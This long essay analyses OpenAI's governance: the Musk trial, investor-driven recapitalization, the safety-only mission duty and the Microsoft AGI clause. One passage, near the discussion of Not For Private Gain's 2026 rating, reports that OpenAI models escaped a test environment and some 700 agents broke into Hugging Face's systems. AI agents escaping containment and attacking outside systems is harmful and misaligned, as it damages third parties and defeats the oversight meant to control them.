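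In January 2026 the judge ruled that the case should go to trial. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that she found the evidence unclear but would not throw out the charitable trust claim. She also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk could not sue because he had given money through intermediaries. That helped donors in general, since wealthy people often give that way.

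Musk dropped his fraud claims just before the trial. Fortune (2026) reported that this left two of the original 26 claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit. In a related claim, he accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Musk sought as much as $134 billion and asked for it to go to OpenAI's charity rather than to him. That request partly answered the objection that he wanted the assets for himself.

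#### Too late

The trial began on 27 April 2026, and the jury heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide, unanimously, that Musk had missed the three-year time limit for suing. He said he had only realised in late 2022, when Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity.

The history of the boxed notice suggests why the jurors may have doubted this. By August 2021, three years before the federal lawsuit, Musk had held the term sheet for OpenAI LP, with its purple warning, for almost three years. The company's existence had been public knowledge for more than two years, and it had taken $1 billion from Microsoft. But the same papers said that the mission would come before profit, so a donor could have found them reassuring and become suspicious only when the sums grew much larger.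 The jury did not have to explain its reasoning, so it is impossible to know how much the term sheet mattered.

The verdict was advisory, so the judge could have disagreed with it and decided the claims herself. She accepted it at once and dismissed the claims orally, including the one against Microsoft. Law360 quoted her as saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", and reported that she would issue a brief written ruling later.

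Neither the jury nor the judge decided the merits. The Decoder (2026) reported that the jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The trial therefore did not establish whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether its leaders had enriched themselves unfairly. The verdict does not prove that OpenAI kept to its mission, or that it did wrong and escaped on a technicality. Even if Musk had won, the ruling would have clarified the rights of donors more than the operating agreement.

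#### The appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to ask the judge for permission to appeal immediately, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. He needed permission because parties normally can't appeal until a case is over, and many of the other claims and counterclaims were still undecided.

The jury in Musk's case was advisory. In Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026), Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, said that advisory verdicts technically have "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal would therefore depend on the judge's own findings. That probably doesn't help Musk much, since appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact, and when he learned of the alleged breach is largely a question of fact.

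Musk's team was preparing the appeal in late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). It is unclear whether he has filed it, and the promised written ruling does not appear to have received press coverage. In July the judge issued an order that could allow Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft to proceed (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*). Those claims are about competition between AI companies, so they are unlikely to settle who can enforce the mission.

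Musk's defeat does not bind the attorneys general, who were not parties to his case. The three-year limit that defeated him would not apply to California's attorney general, who has ten years to bring a case of this kind and so could sue over the 2019 transaction until 2029. But by October 2025, both had chosen to negotiate terms for OpenAI's recapitalization instead of suing to stop it.

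## How the warning lost its place between 2024 and 2026

OpenAI had promised its investors the recapitalization that the attorneys general negotiated over. In 2019, OpenAI persuaded people to join a company that might never make a profit. By 2024, it was raising billions of dollars at a time, and new investors wanted the option to withdraw if it kept the structure described in the notice.

### Money with a deadline

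OpenAI completed a $6.6 billion funding round on 2 October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion. Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024) reported that investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not change to a for-profit structure within two years. Khosla Ventures, which had accepted the mission-first terms in 2019, also invested in the round.

Reports differ on what would have happened if OpenAI had missed the deadline. The Peak, a business newsletter citing the New York Times, said the money would have become debt. heise online's *OpenAI receives fresh money from Microsoft, Nvidia & Co* described bonds that investors could convert into just over 4 per cent of the shares if OpenAI met the conditions. If it didn't, investors could ask for repayment or try to negotiate a larger stake. Both reports probably describe a convertible note, a loan that becomes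 shares once the company meets agreed conditions.

A lender was in a much better position than a member of the LLC. Because the mission-first clause ranked the mission above profit only, OpenAI could have cited it to refuse a member a payout, but not to avoid repaying a loan that was due.

The right to repayment was useful to investors only if OpenAI could pay. The company expected to lose about $5 billion in 2024, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, so it might well have spent the money before the deadline. But the difficulty of repaying $6.6 billion also made the term effective, because it gave OpenAI a strong reason to restructure on time.

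SoftBank attached a bigger condition in 2025. On 31 March it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI Global, LLC, some of it on behalf of co-investors, at a valuation of $260 billion before the new money. SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments. The first $10 billion was due in April, and up to $30 billion more would follow in December if OpenAI Global had completed "a recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year or, in certain circumstances, by early 2026. Otherwise the second payment would be only $10 billion.

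A waterfall is the order in which a company pays out money, and OpenAI's included the profit caps, so SoftBank's announced condition concerned who got paid and how much. It did not require OpenAI to end the nonprofit's control or stop putting the mission first, so the attorneys general could still insist that OpenAI keep both. But the mission-first clause was in the LLC's operating agreement, and when OpenAI replaced the LLC with a corporation, the clause would be lost unless someone wrote it into the new company's documents.

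SoftBank also negotiated a liquidation preference equal to its investment. If the company were sold or wound up, SoftBank would be entitled to its money back before ordinary shareholders received anything. If it had invested $30 billion and only $35 billion was left after the debts, it could take $30 billion, assuming no other investor had an equal or better claim. SoftBank could still lose everything, as the 2023 notice had warned, if nothing was left, but ordinary shareholders would lose their money first. The preference would end if OpenAI listed on a stock exchange, because SoftBank's shares would then become common stock.

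OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, in time for both deadlines. SoftBank paid its remaining $22.5 billion on 26 December, which brought its stake to about 11 per cent, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. In February 2026 SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, this time in OpenAI Group PBC. SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) mentions only "customary closing conditions", presumably because OpenAI had already made the change SoftBank wanted.

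### Ordinary shares and a duty to weigh profit

In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman described the plan as a move from a "complex capped-profit" company to "a normal capital structure where everyone has stock" (quoted in Latsonas, *The Punctilio of Humanity*, 2026). When the recapitalization closed, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 per cent of the new company, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

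OpenAI simplifies when it states on its structure page that all equity holders now own "the same type of traditional stock". The certificate of incorporation authorises about 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to Donovan's *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. SoftBank's terms had entitled it to preferred shares, and the Foundation also has Class N shares, which let it appoint directors. But no investor has a profit cap any more.

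The directors' duties changed as well. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance the shareholders' interests, the stated public benefit, and the interests of people the company materially affects. As Latsonas explains, they do not have to put any of these first, and Delaware's courts have not yet defined what the balance requires.

In the 2023 notice, OpenAI told investors that the company was "under no obligation" to make a profit. The new company's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests, at least outside safety and security. The duty is fairly weak, since a court would probably accept almost any reasonable balance, but it is more than the notice offered.

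Section 367 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the shares sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and the mission. Few shareholders could meet that threshold now. At the $500 billion valuation implied by the Foundation's stake, 2 per cent was worth $10 billion. If OpenAI listed its shares, a holding worth $2 million would be enough. Shareholders could sue if they thought the directors were neglecting either the mission or profit.

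OpenAI's freedom to reinvest remained almost unchanged, because a Delaware corporation's board decides whether to pay a dividend and shareholders cannot normally demand one. OpenAI therefore no longer needs a special notice to keep all its cash for research.

### What the attorneys general obtained

In its May 2025 letter, Not For Private Gain warned that the new company's directors would have no primary duty to the mission unless the certificate of incorporation gave them one. The attorneys general later obtained such a provision, but it covered only safety and security.

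The California Attorney General (2025) set out the terms in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI dated 27 October. Under paragraph 8, the certificate requires the board to "consider only the Mission" on "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise". On those issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The rule also covers everything members of the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee do in that role.

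Delaware's terms are nearly identical to California's. The main difference is that Delaware's statement of no objection, as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), places the duty on "the PBC directors", while California's terms place it on "the PBC Board". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the rule slightly more broadly, as covering safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise "and its technology".

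The new rule is easier to check than the old one because it is in the certificate of incorporation, which is a public filing. Not For Private Gain cites the second paragraph of Article III for the duty. The details of the old rule were in the unpublished Section 6.4. The new rule is also more precise about who must obey it, since it puts the duty on the board, while the notice put it on "the Company".

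Within its limits, the new rule is stricter than the mission-first clause. The clause let managers consider profit as long as they put the mission first, while the new rule bars the new directors from considering profit at all on safety questions.

The mission may also be harder to change than it was under the LLC agreement, whose amendment terms were never public. OpenAI Group needs the nonprofit's written approval to amend Article III, and the nonprofit must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the mission. These powers last only while the nonprofit holds its Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up.

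The attorneys general also kept the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the new company's board meetings but may not serve on the board.

California required the company to give the committee, through a separate contract, "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract, so the public again cannot read the detailed terms, though this time the California attorney general is entitled to a copy.

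### Four decisions under the old and new duties

The table compares the duties in the 2023 notice with the published terms for the new company.

| Decision | OpenAI Global, LLC | OpenAI Group PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a dividend | The company could reinvest all its cash, and caps limited any payouts | Directors balance shareholders' interests with the mission, and there are no caps |
| Delaying a product for safety | The mission came before any obligation to make a profit | Directors may consider only the mission, and the safety committee can halt the release |
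| Merging with a rival project | The mission and the Charter came before profit | Directors balance, unless the merger counts as a safety or security issue; a sale of the company also needs the nonprofit's approval |
| Setting prices | The mission came before any obligation to make a profit | Directors balance |

Directors would probably make the same decision on dividends under either set of duties, because the new directors could also spend all the spare cash on research.

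Suppose a model would earn $2 billion a year and the safety staff want to delay it for six months. The delay would cost about $1 billion in revenue, but the rule bars the directors from counting that as a loss to shareholders. They could still argue that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that the delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. The rule allows these arguments because they are about the mission. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the directors believed them or just wanted the money.

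The mission lost more ground in pricing than anywhere else. Suppose OpenAI could offer its best model free to schools at a cost of $300 million a year. The LLC's managers could have done so for the mission's sake and told investors that profit came second. The new directors can make the same choice, because the public benefit is one of the interests they balance, but they can also refuse because it would cost shareholders too much. Not For Private Gain made a similar complaint about lobbying, where the company's commercial interests might also conflict with the mission.

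A merger is the hardest of the four to classify. OpenAI promised in its Charter to help a safety-conscious rival in order to avoid an unsafe race, so a director could reasonably treat a merger as a safety issue and ignore the cost to shareholders. But a merger is one of the largest financial decisions a company can make, and shareholders who stood to lose billions would insist that the directors weigh their interests.

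The Charter has less force than before. Under the LLC's notice, the Charter's principles and the mission took precedence over profit. The new company must publish the Charter as a description of the principles it will use, but Not For Private Gain pointed out that the promise to help a rival is not in the certificate and so does not legally bind the company. Even if the directors wanted to keep the promise, they would need the nonprofit's written approval to sell the company or its material assets.

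### OpenAI's assessment and its critics'

OpenAI says the new structure keeps "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today" and is a way to make the mission and commercial success "advance together". The boxed notice was a warning that the two might conflict and that investors would then lose out.

Altman still acknowledges that conflict. In *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, Ma (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had put up with an "incredibly complicated structure" because it needed to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". This resembles the reasoning behind the notice, but the certificate now requires directors to put the mission first only on safety and security.

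In November 2025, Not For Private Gain called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the plan it had opposed, though still contrary to the charitable mission. It judged that the mission still took priority over profit in safety and security decisions, but not in other decisions. It considered the nonprofit's power over safety and security decisions the most important change from the original plan.

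The group had two main doubts about whether the nonprofit would use its powers. One was that all the directors except Kolter sat on both boards, so the people responsible for the mission also had to weigh shareholders' interests.

Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 per cent against a removal, about 90 per cent of the remaining shares would have to support it. Removal would become easier if new share issues reduced the Foundation's stake.

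Robert Weissman of Public Citizen was harsher, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, although he was reinstated within days.

Better evidence came out at the Musk trial in May 2026. Kolter testified that the safety committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that there had been no pushback. He did not explain what the delays cost or how long they lasted, so his testimony does not show what would happen if the committee blocked a very profitable product. Tyler Whitmer, one of the lawyers behind Not For Private Gain, worried about that case in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* because the committee's four members are part-time directors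 who would face enormous commercial pressure.

By September 2026 the group was more critical. Not For Private Gain (2026) rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only duty, partly because of an incident OpenAI had disclosed in July. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed testing three days later.

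The incident is strong evidence of poor security but weaker evidence that the directors breached their duty. The duty governs what they may consider, and there is no public evidence that they discussed the tests beforehand or let money influence them. Staff can make a serious mistake without the board having put profit first. OpenAI also made the kind of costly decision the duty is supposed to permit when it paused some training and testing of Astra, then unreleased, as the model approached a critical level of hacking ability.

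Not For Private Gain had a stronger argument when it complained that OpenAI had not defined "safety and security". If the term covers only the release of new models, directors may balance profit and mission on almost everything else. A definition that also covered testing, staffing and competition between laboratories would put the mission first in much more of the company's work. The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to oversee the company.

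The attorneys general had required that, within a year of the recapitalization, a second director serve only on the nonprofit's board. In early November 2026, just after that deadline, OpenAI's structure page still named only Kolter in that role and described the second appointment as a future step. The page may have been out of date on this point, although it listed directors who had joined since the recapitalization.

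### No prospectus yet

If OpenAI went public, its prospectus would have to describe the main risks of investing, which would show what the company now tells investors. On 8 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). It had not decided when to list.

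In September, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, calling it "an ill-advised moment" given "everything happening with safety". OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus as of early December 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether its risk factors include any form of the mission-first clause or the donation line. The company must make the filing public at least 15 days before it formally markets the shares.

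The prospectus will almost certainly have to describe the mission-only duty, because a reasonable investor would want to know that directors must ignore shareholders' interests when they decide whether a model is safe to release. The 1995 statute that protects forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, so OpenAI would also need warnings detailed enough to satisfy the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine.

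The donation line is much less likely to return, because it would be strange for banks to sell shares in a company that might be worth $1 trillion while advising buyers to think of their money as a donation. OpenAI could more easily keep the warning that nobody knows what role money will play after AGI, since that is a prediction about the world and the company has never said it changed its mind.

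## The board's power to decide that AGI had been reached

Most of OpenAI's investors came across AGI only in the boxed notice, which warned that the value of money after AGI was uncertain. For Microsoft, AGI was also the limit of its licence, and OpenAI Nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. On paper, a handful of nonprofit directors could therefore cut Microsoft off from the technology behind many of its new products.

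### Where the power was written

OpenAI wrote on its 2023 structure page that its board determines when the company has "attained AGI", as quoted in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023). According to the page, an AGI system is "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft", which cover only "pre-AGI technology". The intellectual property (IP) here would include the models and the methods for making them.

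No published part of a partnership or operating agreement is known to contain this power. The same page displayed the boxed notice from the operating agreement, but the known versions of that notice give the board no such role. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) doesn't mention one in its summary of the August 2018 term sheet, although the term sheet covered how OpenAI might commercialise its technology. The summary may leave things out, and so much of the agreements is missing that they could still contain the power.

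The board's power to decide that AGI had been reached would naturally belong in the Microsoft contract, because that contract granted the licence. The 36-page 2019 agreement became public as an exhibit at the Musk trial. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the agreement's definition of AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Information reported that Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology through 2030 unless the board decided that AGI had arrived, and that the companies negotiated this provision in 2019.

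The legal weight of the board's decision depends on whether the contract itself named the board. If it did, Microsoft had agreed to accept the board's judgement, within limits. If it only excluded AGI from the licence, the board's decision would be just OpenAI's opinion about its own contract, and a judge could disagree. The Information's account and OpenAI's unqualified statement that the board "determines" the matter both favour the reading that the contract named the board.

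The exclusion of AGI is easier to date. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's July 2019 announcement that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Musk v. Altman day 9* (Piedmont Exedra, 2026), a report on the testimony of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also says that the initial agreements gave Microsoft no interest in technology after AGI.

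OpenAI's founders had thought about reserving such decisions for a board before they launched the charity. In a November 2015 email included in the trial exhibits, Altman proposed bylaws requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. The AGI clause was a weaker safeguard because it let the board keep AGI from Microsoft but did not stop OpenAI from releasing it to everyone else.

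### From a board vote to the end of a licence

In November 2023 the board had six members, so under the usual majority rule four votes would have been enough to declare AGI. The four directors who voted that month to dismiss Altman could also have declared AGI if they had believed OpenAI had built it.

The directors would not have had to consider what Microsoft stood to lose, because under the 2018 term sheet, as The Verge quotes it, their fiduciary duties "flow exclusively to the Nonprofit, not to the Limited Partners". OpenAI's 2019 rule on conflicts of interest might also have kept any director with a stake in the company out of the vote. Such a director could have gained from a declaration that AGI had been reached, since OpenAI would no longer have had to share its best technology with Microsoft.

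Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto some of the company's decisions. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, describes an OpenAI memo from June 2019 on approval rights over "Major Decisions", which included changes to the company's structure, payouts to partners and mergers. These decisions needed the approval of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85 per cent.

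GeekWire's examples do not include a declaration of AGI. But according to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft obtained a right to take part in major decisions that affected its commercial use of the technology. Few decisions would have affected that use more than a declaration of AGI, so Microsoft could have argued that the board needed its consent to make one. I think a court would probably have rejected this argument, because a veto would have let Microsoft cancel the AGI exclusion whenever it would have applied.

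OpenAI's public description gave no notice period and no standard of proof. It did not require the board to test the system, show Microsoft the results or give reasons. However, Nadella testified that Microsoft had the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and they would probably have noticed if a system was close to AGI.

#### What Microsoft would have lost

In Willison's summary, reaching AGI would make Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". OpenAI's own wording was narrower. The licence covered pre-AGI technology, so Microsoft should have been able to keep using the models it already had.

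Later models are harder to classify. Suppose the board declares in March that a very large model is AGI, and in June OpenAI uses it to train a small, cheap model that can answer customers' emails but could not do most jobs. On one reading, Microsoft is entitled to the small model because it is not AGI. On another, the small model is not "pre-AGI" in the ordinary sense, because OpenAI made it after AGI and with AGI's help, so Microsoft's supply of new technology stops in March. The difference could be worth billions, because the small model might be the one that most customers want to buy.

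Microsoft would presumably have kept its financial stake, because OpenAI described the exclusion as applying to licences and commercial terms. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine jokingly imagined OpenAI's board paying the investors their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to work for humanity.

The joke fairly describes how the profit cap and the AGI clause worked together. The cap limited what Microsoft could earn as an investor, and the clause limited what it could earn by using and selling the technology. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, thought income from the technology mattered more. In a July 2019 email quoted by GeekWire, she doubted that the cap was "terribly constraining", since it was larger than 90 per cent of public companies. She added that if OpenAI succeeded, the real money would come from Azure, Microsoft's cloud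 computing business.

The AGI clause was therefore potentially a greater threat to Microsoft than the cap. According to The Information, Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy.

### The definition as a contract term

The contract's definition differs slightly from the Charter's, referring to "*a* highly autonomous system" rather than "highly autonomous *systems* that outperform humans". The 2023 structure page also used the singular, which suggests that whoever wrote it was following the contract.

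The change from plural to singular could decide a case. If OpenAI had one program that beat human lawyers, another that beat human programmers, and hundreds more for other jobs, together they would satisfy the Charter's plural wording. Microsoft could reply that they didn't meet the contract's definition because no single system outperformed humans at most work. OpenAI might then put all the programs behind one interface and call the result a system, and a court would have to decide whether that was enough.

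Each of the other terms allows a similar argument:

- **"Highly autonomous"** could mean that a system works for weeks without help, or only that it completes a task once someone has assigned it. A system that does a month of bookkeeping but needs an accountant to sign the accounts might pass or fail.
- **"Outperforms"** could refer to quality, speed or cost. A translation program that is slightly worse than a good translator but a thousand times cheaper outperforms her in a business sense. The definition also doesn't specify whether the humans are average workers or experts, or whether they may use AI themselves.
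- **"Most"** presumably means more than half, but half of what? It could be half of all jobs, tasks, hours or wages.
- **"Economically valuable work"** probably includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work. Whether it includes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, is less clear.

In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 45 have desk jobs that pay $100,000 a year and 55 do physical work that pays $50,000. OpenAI builds a system that, with almost no supervision, does every desk job better than the person who holds it, but the system cannot control a robot well enough to do any of the physical jobs.

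One reader counts workers and concludes that the system isn't AGI, because it outperforms only 45 out of 100. Another points to the word "valuable" and counts wages instead. The 45 desk workers earn $4.5 million of the total $7.25 million, or 62 per cent, so on this reading the system is AGI. The two readers agree on everything the system can do, and neither has made a mistake.

Counting by value creates a further problem, because the system would change how much work is worth. If it did desk work for almost nothing, wages for that work would fall. If they fell from $100,000 to $40,000, desk work would make up only about 40 per cent of the total value, and the system would no longer count as AGI, even though it was no less capable. The board could avoid this by using wages from before the system existed, but the definition doesn't require it to.

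### Sufficient AGI

In 2023 Microsoft and OpenAI added a more easily quantified test for AGI. Press reports from December 2024, which Willison quotes, described the test based on documents OpenAI had distributed to investors. It required systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, about $100 billion. Microsoft also had to approve a finding that OpenAI had met the test.

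| | AGI | Sufficient AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Added | 2019 | 2023 |
| Test | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | Able to generate about $100 billion in profit |
| Who decides | OpenAI Nonprofit's board | OpenAI, with Microsoft's approval |
| Likely evidence | Comparisons with human workers | Financial forecasts |
| What could pass only this test | A brilliant system with so many equally good rivals that nobody can charge much for it | A hugely popular chatbot that cannot do most jobs |

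It is not entirely clear how the two tests worked together. According to the press reports, the companies would treat AGI as achieved "only when" OpenAI met the profit test. If that is right, a board declaration was no longer enough to end Microsoft's rights, and the 2023 structure page, which mentioned only the board, gave the public an incomplete account. But the page and the documents may have described different routes, with different consequences for Microsoft.

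#### Being able to earn it

A system could pass the test before OpenAI sold it to anyone, because the test was based on the system's ability to make $100 billion in profit, not on profit already earned. For example, if OpenAI finished a system in January and could show that it would probably make $25 billion a year for four years, the system could pass that month.

Testing a system's ability to make a profit suited a company that had promised to put its mission before profit. OpenAI could in theory have given the system away to hospitals and schools and still met the test. If the test had depended on actual profits, OpenAI would have had to make money from the system before it could withhold it from Microsoft.

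The drawback is that the decision depends on a forecast. The reported wording sets no deadline, so an ordinary product that makes $2 billion a year would reach $100 billion in 50 years. It also does not specify whether OpenAI must first subtract the cost of training the system, or what it should assume about competitors. OpenAI would have an incentive to present an optimistic forecast, and Microsoft a pessimistic one.

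#### Microsoft's $92 billion

At the trial, Nadella confirmed that a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, GeekWire reported. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. The projected return was about seven times the investment, far below the hundredfold cap for OpenAI's first investors. Nadella added that the return could just as easily have been zero.

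The figure is close enough to $100 billion to suggest that it was Microsoft's maximum return under its profit caps. A rough calculation supports this. If Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 per cent of the money in 2019, the other partners had put in about $176 million. If their returns were capped at a hundred times their stakes, they could receive up to $17.6 billion, which would bring the total to about $110 billion. No public document shows this calculation, and some of those partners may have had lower caps.

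If this is right, sufficient AGI was a way to protect Microsoft's investment. Microsoft had probably accepted a warning that OpenAI might never make a profit, but it would keep its access to the technology until OpenAI had a system whose profits could pay the early investors in full.

The threshold may also have been rising. GeekWire mentions a footnote in the memo about a 20 per cent annual increase from 2025. Four such increases would raise $92 billion to about $191 billion. If the increase applied to Microsoft's cap, and the profit test followed the cap, each year of delay would have made sufficient AGI harder to reach.

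Microsoft's approval was a further obstacle, but how serious depends on the terms. If Microsoft could refuse for any reason, it could keep its rights almost indefinitely. If it could refuse only on reasonable grounds, its own planning documents might have been used against it, since it would have been hard to argue in court that the system could not produce $92 billion after telling its board to expect that amount.

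### How a declaration might have fared in court

The board never declared AGI, so no judge had to consider these terms. If it had while Microsoft still wanted the technology, Microsoft would very likely have sued for access. American contract law gives a fair idea of the arguments, although the contract's exact wording would have taken priority.

#### Too vague to enforce

Microsoft could have argued that the definition was too vague to mean anything, so the exclusion had no effect and the licence covered everything. Courts are reluctant to accept this argument from companies that negotiated a contract with expert lawyers and then relied on it for years. Courts need only a reasonable basis for deciding whether someone has broken the agreement.

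Judges also have experience with terms of this kind. Merger agreements often let a buyer withdraw if the target suffers a "material adverse effect", a term that usually has no numerical threshold. In *IBP v. Tyson Foods* (2001), Tyson tried to abandon its purchase of a meat company, partly on that ground. Delaware's Court of Chancery found that the company's troubles were not serious enough and ordered Tyson to complete the deal. In *Akorn v. Fresenius* (2018), the same court let a buyer abandon a $4.3 billion purchase of a drug maker whose business had collapsed.

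Whether AGI had been reached would be harder to judge than whether profits had fallen, because there is no agreed way to measure AGI and no earlier case to consult. But if the contract made the board the judge, the vagueness would matter less, because the companies would have agreed on who decides.

#### Honest or reasonable

When a contract leaves a decision to one side, courts may ask whether that side decided honestly or whether a reasonable person could have reached the same decision.

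In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre on condition that he found tenants on leases "satisfactory" to him. California's Supreme Court held that he had only to judge the leases honestly, because whether a lease was satisfactory depended on so many factors. In *Morin Building Products v. Baystone Construction* (1983), General Motors' representative rejected a factory's aluminium walls because their finish looked uneven in bright sunlight. The contract made his decision final, even on "artistic effect". A federal appeals court still applied a reasonableness test, because the building was a factory and its walls did not need to be beautiful.

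A decision about AGI resembles both. The board could measure a system's performance, but it would also have to weigh thousands of kinds of work against each other. If the contract named the board without setting a standard, the honesty test seems somewhat more likely to apply, because the companies had chosen a decision-maker with a charitable mission and no duty to investors. The general preference for objective tests in commercial contracts is a good argument against it.

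The choice between an honesty test and a reasonableness test would hardly matter in a close case. If half the experts thought the system was AGI, a declaration would pass both. The choice would matter if the directors sincerely believed a system was AGI but almost every expert thought it fell short, because their declaration would pass the honesty test and fail the reasonableness test.

Even an honest board could have lost a dispute over what the contract's words meant. Courts normally decide what a contract means, so a judge might have ruled that "most" referred to jobs and that the board had applied the wrong test by counting wages. Microsoft could have used its executives' attitude in 2019 as evidence. If both sides regarded AGI as a distant fantasy when they signed, they probably had in mind something more impressive than a system that barely qualifies under one way of counting.

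#### The wrong motive

Microsoft's other argument would have been that the board had breached the implied covenant by acting in bad faith. A declaration would have been hard to defend if an email had surfaced in which a director wrote that the system was nowhere near AGI but that calling it AGI would force Microsoft to offer better terms. It would also have looked bad if OpenAI had told Microsoft that it had AGI in the same month that it told regulators AGI was years away.

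Wanting to escape the licence would not in itself have been bad faith, because the clause existed so that a charity could keep AGI out of a commercial licence. A board that did this for the sake of the mission would have been using the power as intended. If the system really was AGI, having other motives as well would probably not have mattered much.

*Glaxo Group v. DRIT* (2021) would have helped OpenAI. A drug company owed royalties for as long as a certain patent had valid claims. It gave up the patent and stopped paying. A jury found that it had breached the implied covenant, but Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the verdict because the agreement did not restrict the company's right to give up the patent. Microsoft could have answered that the drug company really had given up the patent, whereas a false declaration of AGI would not have met the condition.

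A lawsuit might have taken years, and the disputed system would probably have been obsolete by the end. Microsoft would therefore have asked for an immediate court order to keep its access during the case. Without one, even a doubtful declaration of AGI would have given OpenAI a strong bargaining position. OpenAI also had reason to avoid a fight because it depended on Microsoft's computers.

### Musk's request about GPT-4

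The only well-known attempt to have a court decide the question came from Musk, who was not a party to the contract. He was already interested in Microsoft's rights in May 2023, when he arranged for his lawyer to review documents at OpenAI's headquarters and wrote in a text message that he worried Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI", according to The Verge.

In his first lawsuit, filed in February 2024, Musk asked the court to rule that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI and so fell outside Microsoft's licence. He asked for a similar ruling on Q*, a system OpenAI was reportedly developing at the time. He argued that the board could not be trusted to decide whether AGI had been reached, because the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked the necessary expertise and independence.

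His evidence included GPT-4's exam results, such as a score around the 90th percentile on the bar exam. He also cited a 2023 paper by Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early but incomplete version of AGI. An incomplete version of AGI is not AGI, however, and passing the bar exam is not the same as doing a lawyer's job. GPT-4 could do very little without a person telling it what to do next, so it was hardly "highly autonomous".

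OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that GPT-4 was not AGI because it could handle small tasks in many jobs, but humans still did vastly more of the economy's work. His conclusion was right, but his comparison differed slightly from the one in the contract. The contract's definition is based on how well a system performs, and a system could outperform everyone on the day it was finished, before it had done any work.

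Musk also faced legal obstacles. He had no rights under the licence, and he wanted the court to limit Microsoft's rights, although Microsoft was not a defendant. And if the contract left it to the board to decide whether AGI had been reached, he was asking a judge to declare something the board had not declared.

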